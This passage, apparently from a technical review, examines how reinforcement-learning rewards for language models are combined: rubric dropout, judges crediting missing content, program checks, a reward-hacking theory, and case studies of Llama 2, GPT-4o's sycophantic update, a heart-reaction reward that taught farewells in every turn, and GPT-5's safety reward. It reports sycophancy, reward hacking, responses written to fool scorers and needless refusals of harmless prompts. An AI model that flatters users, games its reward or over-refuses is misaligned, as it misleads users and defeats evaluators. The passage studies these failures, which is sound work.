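Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the largest model's gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Its peak without dropout was 67.5%, well above either dropout average in the table. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge would therefore gain more by stopping training at the peak than by using dropout. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

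Let f be the share of criteria dropped and δ_i the difference between a response's verdict on criterion i and the group's average verdict. If each criterion drops out independently, a response's lead over the group average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, becomes (1−f) times as large on average. Its variance is

$$f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2\,\delta_i^2$$

Dropout therefore adds the most noise when a response outscores others because of one heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise makes the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion, but it could equally make the model slower to learn an essential point.

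The five-criterion example shows both effects. If each step keeps three of the five criteria, the better answer scores higher in six of the ten possible selections, the ones that include the essential criterion, and lower in the rest. When the group contains only these two answers, the size of the score gap makes no difference to GRPO, so dropout favours the better answer 60% of the time, whereas the full rubric never does. If the essential criterion were worth 7 points, the full rubric would always favour the better answer, and dropout would still favour it only 60% of the time.

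Several criteria may also express the same requirement. If three do, dropping each criterion independently with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the gold score further at every model size. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most lowered the medical score from 28.2% to 27.0%.

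### When the judge credits missing content

Combining verdicts in a better way does not correct wrong verdicts. If the judge wrongly marks the first answer in the example as meeting the essential criterion, that answer scores 13/13, and it would also get full marks if the criteria were grouped.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found that judges often make this mistake. In one case, a rubric required the response to ask where a patient lived. The response only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met. To measure such errors, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 delete the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, the two judges gave credit in 93.1%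 and 95.0% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.5 may have missed some of the required content, but occasional editing mistakes are unlikely to explain such high rates.

MetaRubric changes the judging, the criteria and the weights. The judge gives each criterion three scores, for whether the response satisfies it, contains the required content and supports what it claims. The credit is the lowest of the three:

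$$\rho_i = \min(u_i^{sat},\, u_i^{cov},\, u_i^{sup})$$

After each training stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails, but limits the weights so that an optional point can't outweigh an essential one. It also rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A separate reward measures whether a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone.

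Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, rose from 52.6% before training to 72.4% after ordinary GRPO with fixed rubrics and 78.4% with MetaRubric. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 76.6% without changing the rubrics. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO scored 13.28, slightly above MetaRubric's 13.02. Fan and Yoon ran each setting once, so their evidence that judges give undeserved credit is stronger than their evidence that MetaRubric is the best remedy.

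Removing the checks on content and support lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.22 points, while freezing the criteria and weights lowered it by 3.17. But a new policy trained from the start on the final rubric scored 9.04, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO on the original rubric. The revised criteria were therefore not better for every policy, and they may have helped mainly because they addressed the mistakes the policy was making at the time.

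### Checking criteria with programs

Programs can do part of the judge's work. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use their method, RLR3, to train a model that answers questions about images. For about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the judge, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it. The same language model judges the remaining criteria without seeing the image, because it might otherwise work out an answer that the response never gave.

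RLR3 also changes the aggregation. A response gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. In the five-criterion example, the first answer would score 0 and the better one would keep its 0.54. But the policy learns nothing from a group in which every response fails an essential criterion.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and averaged its scores over 15 benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 73.5. It scored 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 when rewarded only for the final answer, checked by a program, and 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR3. They used the same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint for each run, so these scores are probably somewhat high. They didn't train a model with a judge alone grading the whole rubric, so we can't tell from the benchmark results how much the programs contributed.

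A test of the scoring model does isolate the programs. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,000 faulty responses and counted how often criteria wrongly received credit:

| Faulty response | With programs | Judge only |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the scorer | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Programs reduced the errors by only about 15 to 25%. A language model still has to extract the value for the program to check, and a response can mislead it. On responses written to fool the scorer, the error rate was 21.4% for program-checked criteria and 13.7% for judged ones, although the two sets contain different criteria.

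Program checks and rubrics can also cover different prompts in the same training run. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a study that used program checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either reward alone.

### The argument that effort follows the score

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that no list of criteria can entirely remove reward hacking. They adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result from economics that workers move effort towards tasks their employer can measure.

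Their model has N qualities, of which the reward scores only K. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort B among them, and effort e_i produces quality g_i(e_i), with diminishing returns. The policy acts as if it solved

$$\max_e \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i\big]\,g_i(e_i), \qquad \sum_i e_i \le B$$

Here w_i is how much the developer values quality i, and r_i is its weight in the reward, which is 0 for unscored qualities. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward, rather than the developer's actual aims, drives the policy's behaviour.

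Unscored qualities count for (1−λ) times their true value, and every scored quality counts for more than (1−λ) times its true value. Wang and Huang prove that the policy therefore puts no more effort into any unscored quality than the developer would want, and puts in less than that whenever every quality receives some effort.

For example, suppose accuracy and clarity matter equally, the reward scores only accuracy, with a weight of 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An equal split of effort is best. With λ = 0.5, accuracy counts for 1 and clarity for 0.5, so the policy puts 80% of its effort into accuracy. With B = 1, total quality is then 1.34, compared with 1.41 for the equal split.

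The proof is sound for this model, but its assumptions do not always fit language models. The theorem compares the policy with an ideal division of effort, not with the untrained model. Training can make a policy more capable, in effect giving it a larger budget, so unscored qualities can improve even while they get too small a share. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the medical policy's appropriateness would fall below the untrained model's.

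Wang and Huang's model also assumes that each kind of effort affects only one quality. Checking a calculation can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so rewarding accuracy may also improve coherence. Wang and Huang acknowledge this and argue that some distortion remains unless the qualities are perfectly correlated, but their proof does not cover shared effort. The model also omits cases where effort on one quality harms another. The medical policy wrote four times as much as before, so it had not run out of effort, but its extra advice made the answer worse by hiding the referral.

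The assumption that the reward misses some qualities (K < N) is hard to dispute, since almost anyone could name a quality that a given rubric omits. But the theorem does not quantify the loss from an omission, which may be negligible if the missing qualities matter little or if λ is small.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as a policy gains tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs, each of which may need its own check, and developers are unlikely to write criteria for all of them. As tools are added, the share of qualities measured by the reward would therefore shrink towards zero. They conclude that the distortion must keep growing, but their first theorem shows only that distortion exists, not that it increases as this share falls. They report no experiments.

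### What adding criteria can cure

A new criterion can correct a failure the developer already knows about. Under the weighted sum in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward because no criterion penalized it. With ProRubric's failure clauses, the same recommendation lowered the reward by 5.8 points. In the five-criterion example, a 5-point penalty for missing the essential point would lower the first answer's score from 0.62 to 0.23, below the better answer's 0.54. Under GRPO, this penalty is equivalent to doubling the essential criterion's weight.

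Adding more easy criteria makes compensation worse. If a fifth criterion is added that only the first answer meets, that answer's score rises to 10/15 = 0.67 and the better answer's score falls to 7/15 = 0.47. A longer rubric also doesn't stop a judge from giving credit for missing content, and it may give the policy more chances to exploit that error.

A developer also cannot write a criterion for a failure that nobody has noticed. The researchers saw the fall in appropriateness only because they had kept the physicians' criteria out of training. Adding those criteria to the reward would probably raise the appropriateness score, but the score would no longer be an independent check on the policy.

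## Separate reward signals in released models: Llama 2, GPT-4o and GPT-5

Developers of widely used models also train on several reward signals, but they publish less about the results than researchers do. Meta used a fixed rule to combine two reward models for Llama 2. OpenAI added a reward based on user feedback to GPT-4o's training and withdrew the resulting model within days. For GPT-5, it multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score.

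### Two reward models for Llama 2

Meta trained two separate reward models for Llama 2 (2023), one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two qualities can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb might help the person who asked for them, but they are unsafe. In *Llama 2*, Meta argues that this conflict makes it hard for one model to judge both qualities, because it must distinguish dangerous prompts from harmless ones as well as good answers from bad. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 reward model, by contrast, has five heads on one backbone.

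The annotators also had separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, chose the safer of two responses and labelled whether each one was safe. The helpfulness and safety datasets together held about 1.4 million comparisons. Each reward model also learned from some of the other's data. Helpfulness data made up 10% of the safety model's training data, which improved its accuracy on pairs where both responses were safe.

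The table gives each model's accuracy on held-out pairs. In the clear pairs, annotators had marked one response as "significantly better".

| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear pairs | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

The safety model judged helpfulness poorly, but the helpfulness model judged safety nearly as well as the safety model did. Over all safety pairs, the safety model was 1.7 percentage points more accurate. On pairs where one response was clearly better, its error rate was 5.7%, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model. This difference matters more because those pairs include the most serious failures. These results support a separate helpfulness model more strongly than a separate safety model. They don't show how a single model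 trained on all the data would have performed.

### Llama 2's threshold rule

Meta tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe response. During PPO, the reward for a response came from the safety score R_s or the helpfulness score R_h, both between 0 and 1:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta then reversed the sigmoid that had mapped the scores to this range, rescaled the results to a common mean and spread, and subtracted a KL penalty.

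The threshold is meant to catch unsafe responses to prompts without a tag. On Meta's safety test set, a cut-off of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. For every 100 unsafe responses, it would catch 55 and wrongly flag about seven safe ones. A missed response to an untagged prompt gets its full helpfulness score, so the rule relies heavily on the tags. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer.

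On tagged prompts, helpfulness doesn't count, which could encourage needless refusals. Meta looked for these in a related experiment, training six versions of the model on about 900,000 helpfulness examples and between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data raised the average safety score and left the average helpfulness score unchanged, but the model refused more harmless requests. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, too few to noticeably affect an average score. It wrongly refused far more often on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet.

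The experiment varied the amount of safety data but not the rule for combining rewards, so it doesn't show whether a weighted sum would have done better or worse. The scores also came from Meta's own reward models. As a more neutral check, Meta had GPT-4 compare Llama 2's answers with ChatGPT's. Llama 2 won more than 60% of the time, a smaller margin than under Meta's reward models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

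On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

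OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals with different weights. These signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people may also give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them.

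The same update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" is that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI says user feedback in particular likely amplified the problem, but doesn't claim that the new reward alone caused it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback.

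A new reward can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the primary signal, the flattering answer gets the higher total once the weight on feedback exceeds 0.8. If training also normalises that total, as GRPO does, the primary signal loses influence on every prompt. Adding an uncorrelated signal with the same spread and weight cuts the primary signal's contribution to the advantage to 71% of what it was. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or how it combined the signals, so these numbers only illustrate how the effect could arise.

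### What the tests before release missed

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, a live comparison with the existing version, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and decided to launch the update based on the user results.

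Those A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so they were a poor independent check on a reward built from the same ratings. A policy trained to please users is likely to also please the users in the test.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations and let problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before release. OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback in training to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but it did not publish a new formula.

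The rollback is good evidence that something in the update caused the behaviour, but it can't show which part, because it removed every change at once. A training run that left out only the thumbs signal would show what that signal contributed to the final model. With three changes that may interact, testing every combination would take eight runs. OpenAI's account also contains no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so readers can't tell how large the change was.

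### A published test of a user-reaction reward

Meta has published an experiment that isolates a similar reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would react to a chatbot's message with a heart, which users did for only about 0.1% of messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and changing only the weight on the predicted heart reaction.

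| Weight on heart reactions | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The live test used about a million prompts for each version. Because hearts are rare, the 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a reported confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. The 28% gain is much more certain. Safety scores fell in both versions. The reward model tended to penalise appropriate refusals, since users seldom give a heart to a response that refuses their request.

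The trained models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages in the training data that contained "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to exploit this and sometimes said goodbye in every turn, even when the user had typed gibberish.

This supports part of OpenAI's explanation, because a modest weight on user reactions was enough to lower other scores and produce reward hacking. But Han and colleagues studied cheerfulness and farewells rather than agreement with false claims, so the experiment can't confirm that user feedback made GPT-4o sycophantic. Their setup may also differ from OpenAI's. Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so responses to the heart-reaction prompts got no helpfulness score that could penalize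 a needless goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which resembles giving a length reward only for correct answers.

The results also show why user tests can be misleading. Across ten earlier models that had not trained on the heart reward, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with users' actual heart reactions, so a developer who checked the reward model only against clicks would have found nothing wrong.

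### GPT-5: a reward against sycophancy

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as a reward, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Like Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, this reward was meant to reduce sycophancy, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how it combined the grade with the other rewards.

On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement. The system card also doesn't state whether the grader used for these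 tests was independent of the one used in training.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI had previously trained models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. This made their behaviour depend too much on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, an earlier reasoning model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model gave the details when the question was neutral and technical, but refused when a rephrased version sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the details even for the neutral version, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for a supplier.

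For GPT-5, reinforcement learning on safety-related prompts scores the answer instead of checking whether the model correctly refused. The reward for response i is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

The safety score s_i is 1 for a response that follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe violation and something in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h_i, also from 0 to 1, can be high because the response does what the user asked, or because it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. A fully helpful answer to a dangerous request scores 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives might score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so training favors refusals that offer alternatives.

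The researchers compared this method with refusal training in two pairs of models. The models in the first, controlled pair had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5's reasoning model, which differ in many respects. Three to five human reviewers compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

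| Pair | Training | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusals (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| | Safe completions (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

A reasoning model also graded answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on other prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

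In the controlled pair, average helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2 and one with concrete alternatives 3. Part of the gain follows from this scoring, because safe-completion training teaches the higher-scoring kinds of refusal. The reviewers' preferences are better evidence that people find the new answers more useful.

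OpenAI reports that GPT-5's fast model improved on illicit requests but did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of multiplying the scores. Before reinforcement learning, Yuan and colleagues also taught the new models to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer and a refusal with alternatives, so even the controlled pair compares two complete methods of safety training. A fair test would train another model with the same examples and scores, but add the scores instead of multiplying them.

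### The same answers under three rules

Suppose answer X scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer Y scores 0.5 and 0.6. A bare refusal, Z, scores 0.1 and 1.0.

| Rule | X (0.9, 0.3) | Y (0.5, 0.6) | Z (0.1, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Llama 2, ordinary prompt | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2, safety prompt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

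X scores higher than Y under the sum but lower under the product. Under Llama 2's rule, X scores higher on ordinary prompts because neither safety score is below 0.15. On safety prompts, Y scores higher than X, but the refusal scores highest if it is also available.

Raising the weight on safety doesn't make the sum behave like the product. Either X or Z gets a higher weighted sum than Y, the balanced response, whatever the weights.

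Multiplying the scores allows more risk than OpenAI's description implies. Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy. Yet Y's safety score of 0.6 means it violates the policy to some degree, and it still earns three times as much reward as the harmless refusal. If the safety model gave Y 0.1 instead, its reward would fall to 0.05 and the refusal would earn more. The strictness of this method therefore depends on how steeply the safety score falls for minor violations.

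Llama 2's threshold has the opposite weakness on ordinary prompts. Lowering X's safety score from 0.30 to 0.16 leaves its reward at 0.9, but lowering it to 0.14 cuts the reward to 0.14. Small errors in the safety score can therefore change the reward sharply near the threshold, though they have no effect well above it. Even at 0.14, X's reward is higher than the refusal's 0.1, because the rule compares X's safety score with the refusal's helpfulness score.

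### Formulas and rules disclosed in 2026

Technical reports from 2026 describe several other combinations. *QUEST* (2026) trains research agents that search the web and cite sources. A checklist produces one score, and a language model produces another by checking the answer's claims against the cited pages. The reward is

$$R = 0.75\,s_{rubric} + 0.25\,s_{fact}\,s_{rubric} = s_{rubric}\,(0.75 + 0.25\,s_{fact})$$

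Accurate citations add nothing to the reward for an answer that fails the whole checklist, and false ones reduce the reward by at most a quarter. An answer that scores 0.9 on the checklist and 0 for its citations gets a reward of 0.675, while one that scores 0.6 on the checklist with perfect citations gets only 0.6. A developer who wanted to rule out unsupported claims would need a stronger penalty.

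Safety rewards can also be simply added together. *SAVeR²* (2026), a method for reasoning models, adds weighted scores for consistency, usefulness and avoiding malicious content to another safety reward. Weighting the three scores equally gave the best results on two safety benchmarks, while quadrupling the weight on consistency or usefulness made training unstable and lowered the final scores. The benchmarks measure safety, so they don't show which weights produce the most useful answers.

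Two reports describe different ways to discourage long answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses separate rewards for tasks with checkable answers and for open-ended tasks. On open-ended tasks, a judge model compares the response with a fixed reference answer, and excessive length lowers the judge's confidence that the response is better. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reduces a reward model's raw score in proportion to excess length, but only if the score is positive. The position of zero on the scale therefore determines which long answers are penalized, which is a weakness if the scores come from Bradley–Terry training and have no fixed zero.

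*AgentOmnia* (2026) chooses the type of reward for each task. A router uses the task's metadata to select fixed rules, a rubric or both, and each returns 0 or 1. If a rule-based check fails to run, a language model judges the response instead, so a software error doesn't count as a wrong answer.

### A reward that spread beyond its prompts

A reward used only on particular prompts can also change how the policy responds to other prompts. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a separate reward for playful, knowledgeable answers. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this reward also happened to favour metaphors about goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it scored outputs with these words higher than other outputs for the same task.

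OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, so the habit was strongest where the reward applied but also appeared elsewhere. OpenAI suggests that later training spread the habit further by reusing the model's own answers as examples.

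This diagnosis is stronger than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI compared the reward for outputs with and without the words and tracked the habit through training. It still doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward. The same kind of spread could have contributed to Llama 2's false refusals, since training on dangerous prompts also changes the network that answers harmless ones.

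OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never offered that personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI had to instruct its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them.
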